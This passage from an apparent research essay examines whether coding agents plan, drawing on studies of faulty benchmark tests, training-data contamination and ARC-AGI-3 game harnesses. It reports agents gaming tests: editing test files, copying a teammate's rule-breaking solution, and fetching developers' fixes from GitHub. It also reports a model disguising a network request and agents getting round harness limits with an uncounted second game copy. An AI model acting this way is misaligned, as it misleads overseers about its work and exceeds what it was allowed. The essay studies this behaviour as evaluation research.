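These differences are hard to reconcile with a fixed aim of passing the tests. The formula from MacDermott and colleagues can be applied by treating each LiveCodeBench task, rather crudely, as a choice between the tests and the written task. GPT-5 then scores 0.41 towards the tests under the looser instructions and 0.64 towards the written task under the strict ones, which explained what to do about a wrong test. GPT-5 and o3 also usually stopped passing impossible tasks once they could hand them back, though an agent determined to pass would have no reason to do so.

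The higher rates on SWE-bench may partly reflect honest mistakes. A wrong expected value is harder to recognise in a large repository, and an agent might reasonably assume that the test clarifies a vague report. This would also explain why GPT-5 passed more of the tasks with one altered value than of those with an open contradiction.

The rates are approximate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, left out 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with an altered value and 66 of the 348 with a contradiction because the changed test files were broken. Zhong and colleagues had checked that the developer's own repair failed the altered tests, but this check could not catch broken test files, which the repair would also fail. An agent could have passed these tasks only by changing the test file, so the rates on tasks with working test files may be somewhat higher.

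A newer model did better in a similar test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass that test. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule in 7 per cent of cases. In a further experiment, agents broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases after reading a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and in 4 of 68 cases without the sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases, even after seeing a teammate's rule-breaking solution accepted.

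### Faulty tests in real tasks

Benchmarks also contain such conflicts by accident. Researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to produce V2. They repaired 391 tasks and retired 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours checking the problems that automated audits had flagged.

| Main defect | Tasks repaired or retired | Usual effect |
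|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading set-up or environment | 247 | Rejects correct work |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | Rejects correct work |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Rejects correct work |
| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | 34 | Accepts incomplete work |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 22 | Makes the task too easy |
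| Other | 21 | Mixed |

In 156 tasks, more than a fifth of the original set, the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions omitted or contradicted. One task asked for a program that lists installed applications and told agents to keep the names as found. Agents therefore reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No system solved this task until the engineers added the missing rule, after which all five systems they compared solved it. Of 27 tasks repaired in this way, every earlier system had failed 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

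So agents that cannot see the tests mostly build what the text describes. One would expect this from an agent that pursues the user's intent, but also from one that aims to satisfy the grader, since the text is its best guide to what the hidden tests check.

Passing the tests is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing the user's objective when the tests check little of what the user asked for. In one retired task, an agent had to add a cache, but the tests checked only how it handled errors, so a cache that never returned anything would have passed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also reports that a frontier model copied the developer's published repair from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those still passed once the evaluators blocked GitHub. The copying makes the score a less reliable measure of ability, but it does not show whether the model was trying to meet the user's request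 or only to pass the tests, because the developer's repair would do both.

In V2, agents can connect only to the model, and the evaluators apply each patch to a fresh copy of the repository before grading it, so that the agent's other changes cannot affect the result. Under these conditions the systems tested resolve between 87.2 and 99.4 per cent of the tasks. Because the text and the tests now agree, these scores measure competence but do not show which objective the agents pursue.

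### An unintended objective or a habit

An agent that satisfies a faulty test against the user's wishes may be pursuing an objective nobody intended, using the code as a means to pass the tests. It may also just be repeating what training rewarded. Training usually rewards runs that pass the tests, which makes whatever the agent did in those runs more likely. If the tests in some training tasks contradict the instructions, as they did in many SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the agent will be rewarded for fitting its code to the tests rather than following the instructions. It could learn to do this without representing a grader or a score. An unintended objective could lead the agent to find new ways of passing in unfamiliar settings, while a habit should weaken as the setting becomes less like training. Only pursuing the objective would count towards the planning condition.

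Psychologists distinguish habits from goals by changing the value of the outcome. After a rat learns to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food unpleasant. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing to get the food, but if it continues, pressing has become a habit. *ImpossibleBench* ran a mild version of this test by removing the words "pass all tests" from its loosest instructions. The cheating rates for GPT-5 and o3 on LiveCodeBench stayed above 85 per cent, which suggests that the models tend to aim at passing the tests by default. The strictest instructions made passing plainly worthless to the user, and GPT-5 then stopped cheating almost completely, which would be unexpected if this were simply a habit.

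Vaid came closer to the psychologists' experiment by showing agents a teammate's rule-breaking solution and changing only the record of what had happened to it. When the record showed that the solution had been accepted, 96 per cent of agents copied the method. When an added line showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68 per cent still copied it. In another experiment an AI reviewer rejected nearly every such solution, but 59 of 172 agents broke the rule after seeing one. The agents were therefore somewhat sensitive to whether the method would succeed, but many copied it even when it had evidently failed. Vaid suggests that the record gave them both permission and a working method. The second explanation requires no objective beyond continuing the pattern in the context.

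James's test gives similarly mixed results. OpenAI's models used four different methods to pass the contradictory SWE-bench tests, each in more than 14 per cent of their passes, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. When Zhong and colleagues undid such edits before scoring, Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate fell sharply. An agent set on passing should have switched to another method, though Opus may not have known that its edits no longer counted. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that more models tended to try to game the grading on harder tasks, as one would expect if agents turned to other means when honest work failed.

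Two further benchmarks are less useful for this purpose, despite their high rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Agents took them in 21 to 76 per cent of cases, and a prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 points, but some agents may not have noticed that they were using a shortcut. *SpecBench* (2026) compares visible tests of single features with hidden tests that combine them. Every frontier agent did nearly perfectly on the visible tests, and the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by 28 points for each tenfold increase in code size. But an agent that sincerely tries to build a large program can also get each feature right and fail to make them work together.

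The strongest evidence against a stable unintended objective is how much the behaviour varies with the setting. A single sentence can multiply the rate several times or nearly eliminate it, and models that game one benchmark often behave well on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in *BAITBENCH*, whereas *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that early reports of such behaviour no longer apply to recent Claude models. The most likely explanation is that agents infer from the context what will count as finishing the task, and that training has biased this judgement towards passing tests. An agent could still plan towards whatever end it has inferred. The variation makes a hidden aim that persists against clear instructions less likely, but these experiments cannot exclude one, because an agent with such an aim might also behave well when it expected a check.

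### Assigned and lasting objectives

Whether the agent aims to fix the code or to pass the tests, its objective normally comes from the user's request and ends with the run. Carlsmith's definition allows such objectives. Even a short-lived objective can lead an agent past limits that people have set. Gemini, for example, disguised a network request in a run capped at 50 minutes.

The case for requiring a longer-term objective concerns power-seeking. Levinstein and Rushing distinguish control over resources that people need, such as money or other people's work, from the robustness of a plan, meaning that the agent can still reach its goal if circumstances change. Someone who has money for a taxi to the airport has a more robust plan than someone who depends on the bus. Robustness is worth pursuing when the goal is distant. Someone making a sandwich from ingredients at home can work out every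 step and needs no extra resources, but someone who wants a career in technology benefits from a degree that will be useful whichever companies survive.

Fixing a reported bug is much more like the sandwich, since the code is already in the repository and the task will soon be over. An agent might still make its plan more robust by copying a file before running a risky command, but this doesn't give it the kind of power that threatens anyone. Levinstein and Rushing think the same could be true of far more capable systems, which would seek control over resources only if their particular goal called for it. They still put the chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity at about 25 per cent.

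However, an assigned objective can be long-term. A user can ask an agent to keep a calendar service running indefinitely, which would give the agent a reason to secure backups, permissions and its own continued operation. Such an assignment could meet Carlsmith's later condition that the motivation reach far enough into the future for power to be useful, even if the agent had no aims of its own.

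Current agents show little sign of carrying unassigned objectives from one task to the next. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted rule-breaking solution broke the rule again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. The rate was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so the tendency depended mostly on the context. An objective that training had put into the model itself would return in every run, but each run would pursue it only on its own task unless the agent could store plans for later runs to follow.

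## How much success depends on familiar repositories

The code and repairs behind SWE-bench have been public for years, so a language model has probably read much of this material in training, including the bug reports and discussions. Researchers call the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in training data *contamination*. Contamination is the strongest empirical case for the pattern-completion account, because an agent that has seen a repair can reproduce it without working anything out.

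If the calendar program were a famous project, a model might *recall the fix* and write out the developer's change to `parse_day` as soon as it read the report. It might *recall the layout* and go straight to `storage.py` without knowing how the developer had repaired the fault. Or it might use *general skill* with code to find the fault by searching and reading, as it would in an unfamiliar project. The patch could be the same in all three cases, but only recalling the fix would make planning unnecessary.

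### Recalling the fix

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of them. In one task the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so they reject correct patches that use another name.

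Faulty tests can also reveal contamination, since an agent can pass them only by a lucky guess or by having seen the answer before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled Django adding this parameter around version 4.1.

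OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the developer had added when given a task's identifier and part of a sentence. Claude quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini reproduced a patch from the identifier alone. GPT-5 could see the real fix and might have revealed some of it, although another model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI concludes that every model it tested had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, but it does not report how many.

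The Decoder's news report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better, though the evidence also implicates OpenAI's own model. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same kind of probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no complete patch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation and estimates that about 30 per cent of Pro's tasks are broken, because of faulty tests and instructions rather than contamination. Before *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired such tasks, systems mostly failed those whose tests required something the instructions left out. This suggests that models remembered little about Pro's tests.

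In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common recall is on Verified. Human experts split each bug report into pieces ordered from general to specific. The researchers gave a model the task's identifier and a few pieces, without access to the repository, and revealed more in each round. They checked each answer for details specific to the task that were not in the prompt. For every model, more than 65 per cent of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and for more than 18 per cent the model produced concrete content from the patch or its tests.

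The 65 per cent includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it may have guessed. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) cites a study in which models gave the right path for up to 76 per cent of files in their training data, but also for up to 53 per cent of files outside it. The 18 per cent is therefore the better guide to how often a model remembers the fix itself.

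A model that can recite a fix on request may still not use it while working. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine Verified tasks five times each in separate sessions, assuming that remembered answers would be the same each time and reasoned ones would vary. On two tasks, the model wrote the same working patch all five times, in about five seconds and without any analysis. On a third, it wrote nearly the same patch each time, but the patch differed from the developer's. On the other six, it analysed the bug first and its patches varied. One of those six was the task on which Opus 4.5 had quoted the comment in OpenAI's test.

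Repetition is an uncertain sign of memory, however. One of the two repeated patches corrects the pattern that Django uses to check usernames. The bug report states the corrected pattern, so the model could have copied it from the prompt. Song also chose these tasks because of earlier reports of recall, so the experiment does not measure how common recall is.

*BenchChecker* (2026) removes tasks that it identifies as contaminated and recomputes the scores of leading submissions. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark covering other programming languages, the top ten submissions lost about 20 per cent of their score on easy bugs and 40 per cent on medium ones. The paper infers that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. Those submissions did not use models as recent as GPT-5 or Claude 4, and a contamination detector may also flag bugs with an obvious repair, which agents would solve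 without having seen them before.

### Comparing the patches with the developers' own

If agents often recalled the fix, many of their successful patches should be near-copies of it. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) checked this on two kinds of task, writing tests and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). It used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of added lines that two patches share divided by the total number of different lines they add. If an agent and a developer each add four lines and two are the same, there are six different lines, and the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. An exact copy scores 1.

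Successful refactoring patches had an average similarity of 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, and successful test-writing patches averaged about 0.1. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the agents were writing their own code, though they say this does not rule out contamination. The refactoring patches overlap more than the scores suggest, because two patches of equal length with a similarity of 0.51 share about two thirds of their lines. But refactoring often moves existing code, and those lines would be the same whoever moved them. The low scores for tests are weak evidence too, since two programmers working independently would rarely write the same tests.

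*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared patches more carefully for 60 bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across several cooperating processes or computers. Ten models produced 204 successful patches, and the researchers could compare 155 of them with the developers' code. Only 5 contained the developer's fix, and another 38 were logically equivalent but written differently. The researchers also read the 53 patches closest to the developers' and found that 47 were for six bugs that have few natural fixes. They found no relationship between success and how recently a developer had fixed the bug or how popular the project was. Such a relationship would be expected if exposure in training mattered much, but a weak one could easily go unnoticed with only 60 bugs.

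*PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that agents find with those that maintainers fixed, found no sign that agents favoured bugs fixed earlier or later. This test can detect contamination only if the model's training data ends partway through the period the benchmark covers.

Agents can also look up a fix instead of remembering it, as they did on SWE-Bench Pro. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) reports that agents used issue numbers in the workspace's folder names to search for and retrieve the later changes that fixed the bugs. Its evaluators discard and repeat such runs.

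The main evidence on the other side concerns security. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 300 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75 for similarity to the developer's patch in wording and structure. On average, 25 per cent of the agents' patches passed this threshold, against 11 per cent when the same models saw only the vulnerable code and had no tools. They suspect that seeing more of the code helps the model remember the developer's patch.

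A simpler explanation is that the agents produced more correct patches because they could run the program and fix their mistakes, and correct patches for small faults look alike. In Shen and colleagues' example, the developer and the agent added the same boundary check in the same place, which is a standard repair for this kind of fault.

In a more informative test, they moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the projects and altered the surrounding code so that the developer's patch no longer fitted. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the reported crash in 97.2 per cent of the 213 new tasks, compared with 97.3 per cent of the original 300. The two sets contained different vulnerabilities, and stopping a crash is a weak test of a patch. Only 59.2 per cent of the new patches also removed the fault on other inputs and kept the program's normal behaviour. Still, the agent's high success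 rate at stopping crashes evidently did not depend on reproducing the developer's patch.

### Recalling the layout

A model may be familiar with a famous repository even if it hasn't memorized the repair. Chen and colleagues tested for this with SchrodingerRepo, a system that makes each SWE-bench Verified task unfamiliar through four changes, applied separately or together.

- *Rewritten issue.* One model rephrases and reorders the bug report and removes incidental details. Another checks that nothing essential is missing, and an engineer reviews the result. The code stays as it was.
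- *Renamed symbols and paths.* A translator between the agent and the repository replaces the project's own names for files, modules, classes and functions. It turns the agent's commands back into the real names before running them, so the program itself never changes. Names that belong to Python or to outside libraries stay the same.
- *Reordered files.* The system shuffles the functions and classes within a file, but never puts a definition ahead of another that it needs when the file loads.
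- *Rewritten code.* A model restates the code around the fault in a different form that should behave identically, bug included.

After reordering or rewriting code, Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests. They kept a version only if every test that used to pass still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. To save computing time, they changed only the files or code that the developer's repair touched.

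The system renames code one word at a time. Django's `QuerySet` class, which represents a database query, appears to the agent as `LedgerSuite`. "Query" becomes "Ledger" in the project's other names too, so related names still look related. When the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the translator searches the real files for `QuerySet` and returns the matches under the new names. A model that knows Django well can no longer go straight to the file where it expects to find `QuerySet`.

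The agent was mini-SWE-agent. Chen and colleagues averaged the results over three differently transformed versions of each task.

| Tasks resolved on SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original repository | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Rewritten issue only | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Renamed symbols and paths only | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Reordered files only | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
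| Rewritten code only | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

With all four changes, success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest drop was for a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which went from 56.7 to 42.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop is not comparable with the others. Renaming caused most of the decline. On its own, it lowered DeepSeek's success rate as much as all four changes together, and GPT-5.1's nearly as much.

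The agents also took more actions, with the average run growing from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek, from 20 to 33 for GPT-5.1 and from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4 mini. Exploration (moving around the repository, searching, reading and running small probes) made up 83.6 per cent of the extra actions for DeepSeek and 81.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. Few of an agent's steps are edits anyway, so the number of extra actions is more striking than the share spent on exploration.

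One Django bug shows what the extra work involved. The framework was overwriting a display method the user had written. In the original repository, the agent searched for the method's name in the folder where Django keeps such code and found the faulty line almost immediately. In the transformed repository, it listed the files, looked through the top-level folders, searched the code and tests for anything about display, and reproduced the bug in a small example to confirm the location. It submitted the same patch in both cases, but took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the transformed one.

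Renaming removes information as well as familiarity, though. A programmer who had never seen Django would learn something about the class from the name `QuerySet`, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. Chen and colleagues address this with 110 tasks from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, all newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model resolved 17.27 per cent of them both with and without the changes, but with the changes it took 8 per cent more actions and read 22 per cent more text. They conclude that the changes remove familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

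The unchanged success rate is weak support for this, because 17.27 per cent of 110 is only 19 tasks. A drop as large in proportion as the one on Verified would have been four or five tasks, and a rerun with nothing changed might lose as many. The number of actions is better evidence. If the new names were merely confusing, they should have caused about as much extra searching on new tasks as on old ones, but the increase was 8 per cent on the new tasks and 76 per cent on Verified. The increase was also larger in popular, long-established projects. Since the models could not have seen repairs for issues that did not yet exist when they were trained, this suggests that they remember the layout of well-known repositories.

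Questions about code, which can be answered without writing a patch, provide a further check. On 144 questions about three repositories, the changes lowered GPT-5.4 mini's average score from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek's average fell only from 73.0 to 72.4, but the model took 43 per cent more actions.

### Skill with unfamiliar code

The agents kept most of their success when familiar cues were removed. GPT-5.4 mini kept about 76 per cent of its original success rate, GPT-5.1 about 81 per cent and DeepSeek about 92 per cent. These shares are only a rough measure of general skill. A model might recognise Django despite the new names, as Gemini recognised the game Sokoban in a disguised planning problem, and then recall the fix. On the other hand, some of the lost success may be due to the new names being less helpful.

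None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026. A stronger model may lose more of its success because it has memorised more, or it may explore well enough not to need its memory. DeepSeek explored far more than the two GPT models and lost a smaller share of its success, which favours the second possibility, but this compares only three models.

Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, tested general skill more directly, using answers that no model could have memorised. They took tests from real Python projects, had a model change the inputs and some of the names and structure, and reran the code to get new correct values. They then hid a value and asked an agent to work it out. In the calendar program, for example, a changed test might save seven appointments and delete two in different files, and the agent would have to say how many the program reports.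 Accuracy fell sharply when the agent had to combine information from many places, read more than about 600 lines of relevant code, or follow more than about 100 steps of execution. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, so agents of that generation had some general skill, but it declined sharply on the kind of reasoning that large repositories require.

DDBench also suggests that scores on Verified make models look more similar in general skill than they are. Six models with published scores between 73.8 and 80.8 per cent on Verified scored between 9.7 and 51.6 per cent on DDBench's hardest bugs. Familiarity may have raised the weaker models' scores on Verified, but DDBench's bugs also require a different kind of reasoning, about the timing of events across several processes.

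The data support all three claims to different degrees. Models can recall some fixes, but comparisons of patches suggest that copying accounts for a minority of their successes. The evidence that they recall the layout of famous repositories is stronger, at least for the mid-range models that Chen and colleagues tested. Models also have general skill, but nobody has yet measured it separately from recall in the strongest models.

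### Whether familiarity counts against planning

Human engineers rely on familiarity too. Someone who has maintained Django for years knows which file to open when a query goes wrong, and they are still planning the repair. Carlsmith's definition requires a system to plan on the basis of models of the world, but the system can build those models before or during the task. An agent that remembers where Django keeps its query code has part of a model of its environment before it opens a file. The remembered layout may belong to another version of the project, so the agent also has to notice when the files differ from what it remembers.

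Recalling the fix, by contrast, is like the chess program playing from its opening book. A success that comes from recall is not evidence that the agent can plan, though it does not show that the agent is unable to. In the study of plan compliance, agents could have recalled the correct patches that they wrote without testing.

The `edit_only` case falls somewhere between copying and planning. GPT-5.2 remembered a fact about a later version of Django rather than reciting a patch. It noted that the code in front of it probably predated the change and wrote that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. If it added the parameter because of that prediction, it was choosing an action for its predicted effect, which was to pass the hidden tests, and that is closer to planning than to copying.

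SchrodingerRepo is also close to the test of the behavioural reading proposed in the first section. The agents mostly still reached a working fix, and they adapted by exploring more, which supports the reading. Their lower success rate counts against it only if the changes to the repositories would not have hindered a programmer, and nobody has tested programmers on the transformed repositories.

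Some agents' early stopping is harder to excuse. Each run allowed up to 250 actions, but GPT-5.4 mini used about 20 on average in the transformed repositories and lost nearly a quarter of its successes. A programmer in an unfamiliar codebase would normally keep reading until it made sense. GPT-5.4 mini did read more than it had in the original repositories, but often not enough, as though it had not detected how much information about the code it was missing.

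## Whether the ability extends beyond software repair

An agent that repairs a repository it has never seen is still working in software, which gives planners help that few other settings offer. If coding agents depend on that help, their success with code is weak evidence that they could plan in other settings.

### What software makes easier

| Feature of software | How it helps a planner | Where it is missing |
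|---|---|---|
| The state is text | The agent can read the rules that govern the program and need not infer them, so building a *model* is easier | A live service whose data the agent cannot see |
| Actions can be undone | The agent can try an edit without first *predicting* the damage | Sending an email, or deleting the only copy of a file |
| Execution mostly repeats | One run usually shows what an action does, so the agent can *correct its model* quickly | Bugs that depend on timing |
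| Feedback is fast | A short step and a check can replace a *long plan* | A change whose effects appear months later |
| Tests state the goal | The agent need not work out its *objective* or when to stop | A vague request, or a matter of taste |

Removing one of these aids does not always make agents perform worse. When Lin and colleagues kept Claude Code and Codex from running any code, the two agents solved almost as many SWE-bench tasks as they did when they could run it, so fast feedback contributed little there. Incomplete goals hurt performance more, since systems mostly failed the SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose instructions left out something the hidden tests required. Agents also do much worse on bugs in distributed systems, which may not recur on every run, though these bugs are harder in other ways too.

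Tests help even before an agent starts work, because developers can train it on a great many tasks and use tests to check its work on each one. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models can automate any field where the underlying model already knows enough and answers can be checked exactly, and it expects them to do badly elsewhere. Programming meets both conditions, so on this view much of coding agents' competence comes from the field they work in.

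### Games without instructions

The foundation designed its benchmark, also called ARC-AGI-3, so that prior knowledge would be of little use. Its turn-based games are played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A game offers some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and assume only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. An easy first level teaches the basic mechanics, and later levels combine them. So a player has to explore, build a model of the rules, work out the goal, and then plan and carry out a solution. These abilities cover every part of Carlsmith's definition, and finding the goal goes beyond it, since he allows someone else to assign the objective.

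The score rewards economy as well as success. Each level that a player completes earns

(human actions / player's actions)²,

with the ratio capped at 1.15. The human figure is roughly the median among the testers who finished the level. If they needed 10 actions and an AI needs 20, it scores 25 per cent, and if it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. An AI that plays the first three levels of a five-level game at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. Trying everything until something works therefore earns very little.

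ARC-AGI-3 removes only some of the advantages that software gives an agent. The player gets no written rules or stated goal, and undoing a move or restarting a level does not restore the actions already used. But the game shows its state as an exact grid, responds immediately, behaves the same way every time, and does not change while the player thinks.

People can solve every game the first time they play it, but when the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation keeps most of the games private. It published 25 easier games as a demonstration, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and reserves another 55 for its competition.

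### Turning a game into a program

Mistakes set an agent back in such games, so it helps to try moves somewhere else first. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had Codex write a Python program that imitates each game. He gave the agent no rules or hints about particular games, and asked it to work as follows.

1. *Observe.* The agent plays some moves, and the harness saves the grid after each one.
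2. *Model.* The agent writes functions that take the current state and an action and return the next state.
3. *Check.* A verifier program replays the recorded moves through the model and compares the predicted grids with the saved ones.
4. *Simplify.* The harness repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with general rules, because a simpler program that fits the same record is more likely to work on later levels.
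5. *Plan.* The agent looks for a sequence of actions that wins inside the model.
6. *Execute.* Another program plays that sequence in the real game, comparing prediction and result after every move, and stops at the first mismatch.

Suppose pressing a key has moved a blue square one cell to the right three times, and the agent has written that the key always does this. On the fourth press, the square stays where it is, next to a grey cell, so the check fails. If the agent now writes that the square stops at column 20, its model will fit the record but probably fail on the next level. The simplification step should lead it to the better rule, that grey cells block movement.

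The agent finished 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, averaging 58.1 per cent, and 8 with GPT-5.4, averaging 41.3 per cent. Service failures and usage limits cut short seven of the ten games that GPT-5.5 did not finish, so its average may be a little low. Results also varied widely between runs. GPT-5.5 used 1,586 actions on the first level of one game without completing it, although the weaker GPT-5.4 completed four levels of the same game. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong model too early and keeps refining it. OpenHands similarly patched one error after another without reconsidering its diagnosis.

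When the agent follows the whole procedure, it chooses its moves because a model predicts that they will win, which is what the causal reading of the planning condition requires. The model is an ordinary file, so researchers can open and test it without having to decode it from activations. But the agent could also send moves directly to the game, so the scores do not show how many moves came from a plan.

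The procedure also gives the agent much of what software normally provides. The imitation of the game is text, the agent can run it repeatedly without using moves in the real game, and the recorded moves act as tests. In an early version of the harness, one agent apparently started a second copy of the game to practice moves without having them counted, and another appears to have downloaded material about a game from the web. Rodionov discarded those results and closed the loopholes. A coding agent can probably extend its skill to any environment that a short program can imitate, but many environments, including most that involve people, cannot be imitated this way.

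### What an explicit model adds

The May experiment could not show which parts of the procedure mattered. In July, Rodionov added them one at a time across four versions of the agent (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, 2026).

- The *textual* version has to keep a written description of the game's rules. It can run code but does not have to maintain a simulator.
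- The *executable* version must also maintain a program that models the game, in any form it likes, and code for planning.
- The *simplification* version also receives prompts to simplify and generalise that program.
- The *verification* version must also reproduce the recorded grids exactly, in a fixed format, with checking programs supplied.

Each version played the 25 public games once with each model and level of reasoning effort. The prompts no longer told the agent to run its plans through the program that stops at a mismatch.

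| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% |

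The GPT-5.6 Sol runs used a slightly improved harness, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

Requiring a program did not reliably raise the score. With GPT-5.5, the executable version scored lower than the textual one at both levels of effort. Prompts to simplify usually raised the score, but they lowered it for the weakest combination of model and effort, perhaps because an agent without a stable model has little to gain from reorganising it. The version with verification always scored highest, sometimes by less than a point, and in the main comparison it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the textual version. Changing the model or the effort usually affected the score more than changing the version.

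A low score on one game can move these averages by up to four points. In the run with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification version scored 4.8 per cent on a game where the textual version scored 90.6. Gaps of two or three points between versions are therefore uninformative.

The textual version's instructions required it to model the game in words, so its success does not show that an agent can manage without a model. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) later tested a simplified agent whose prompt asks only that it achieve the goal in the environment's description. The agent may keep notes or write a simulator, but is not required to. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, it averaged 89.6 per cent on the 25 games, against 97.9 per cent for an updated textual agent. It therefore achieved most of the textual agent's performance without being told to build a model.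 Sol may keep an adequate model in its reasoning, or it may need one less than the designers of such agents supposed.

A strong model can also fail to use information it already has. The environment's description says that the agent should restart a level when it has lost and otherwise avoid restarting. In another version, Rodionov had a simple script make that decision instead of Sol, which raised the score from 77.3 to 84.6 per cent at extra high effort. Telling the agent to stop and report when it was unsure also raised scores in all four combinations of model and effort, although the program that received the report offered no advice. Neither change added facts about the games. They may have worked by making the agent reconsider, or only by making it think for longer, since the better-scoring versions also used more computation.

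The same simplified agent, with its code and prompt unchanged, also worked in two other settings. With Sol at maximum effort, it passed 86.9 per cent of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks in which programs keep running while the agent thinks. In AGI Maze, the agent receives the rules but not the map, so it has to remember where it has been. It scored 69.4 per cent there, on a measure that again combines success with efficiency but lacks a proper human baseline. Practising first on seven tutorial mazes with visible maps lowered GPT-5.5's scores in all four comparisons, by 2 to 9 points, and raised Sol's in three out of four, by 1 to 2. The agents already had the rules, so the tutorials may have added little except a longer history to read.

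### How far the scores depend on the harness

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the 25 public games show how much an apparent ability to plan can depend on the program around the model. Sol ran at maximum effort in every row.

| Harness | Average score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness, as of July 2026 | 13.3% |
| The same, with reasoning kept and long histories summarised | 38.3% |
| Codex with general instructions | 89.6% |
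| Codex with a verified program of the game | 98.8% |

The first two figures come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves but not the thinking behind them. When the history grew long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Sol had to interpret the game again each turn and lost any plan it had not written in its visible notes. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction tripled the score and cut the model's output to about a sixth. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told The Decoder that general-purpose settings of this kind are acceptable, but noted "a potential parity issue" when providers use different ones.

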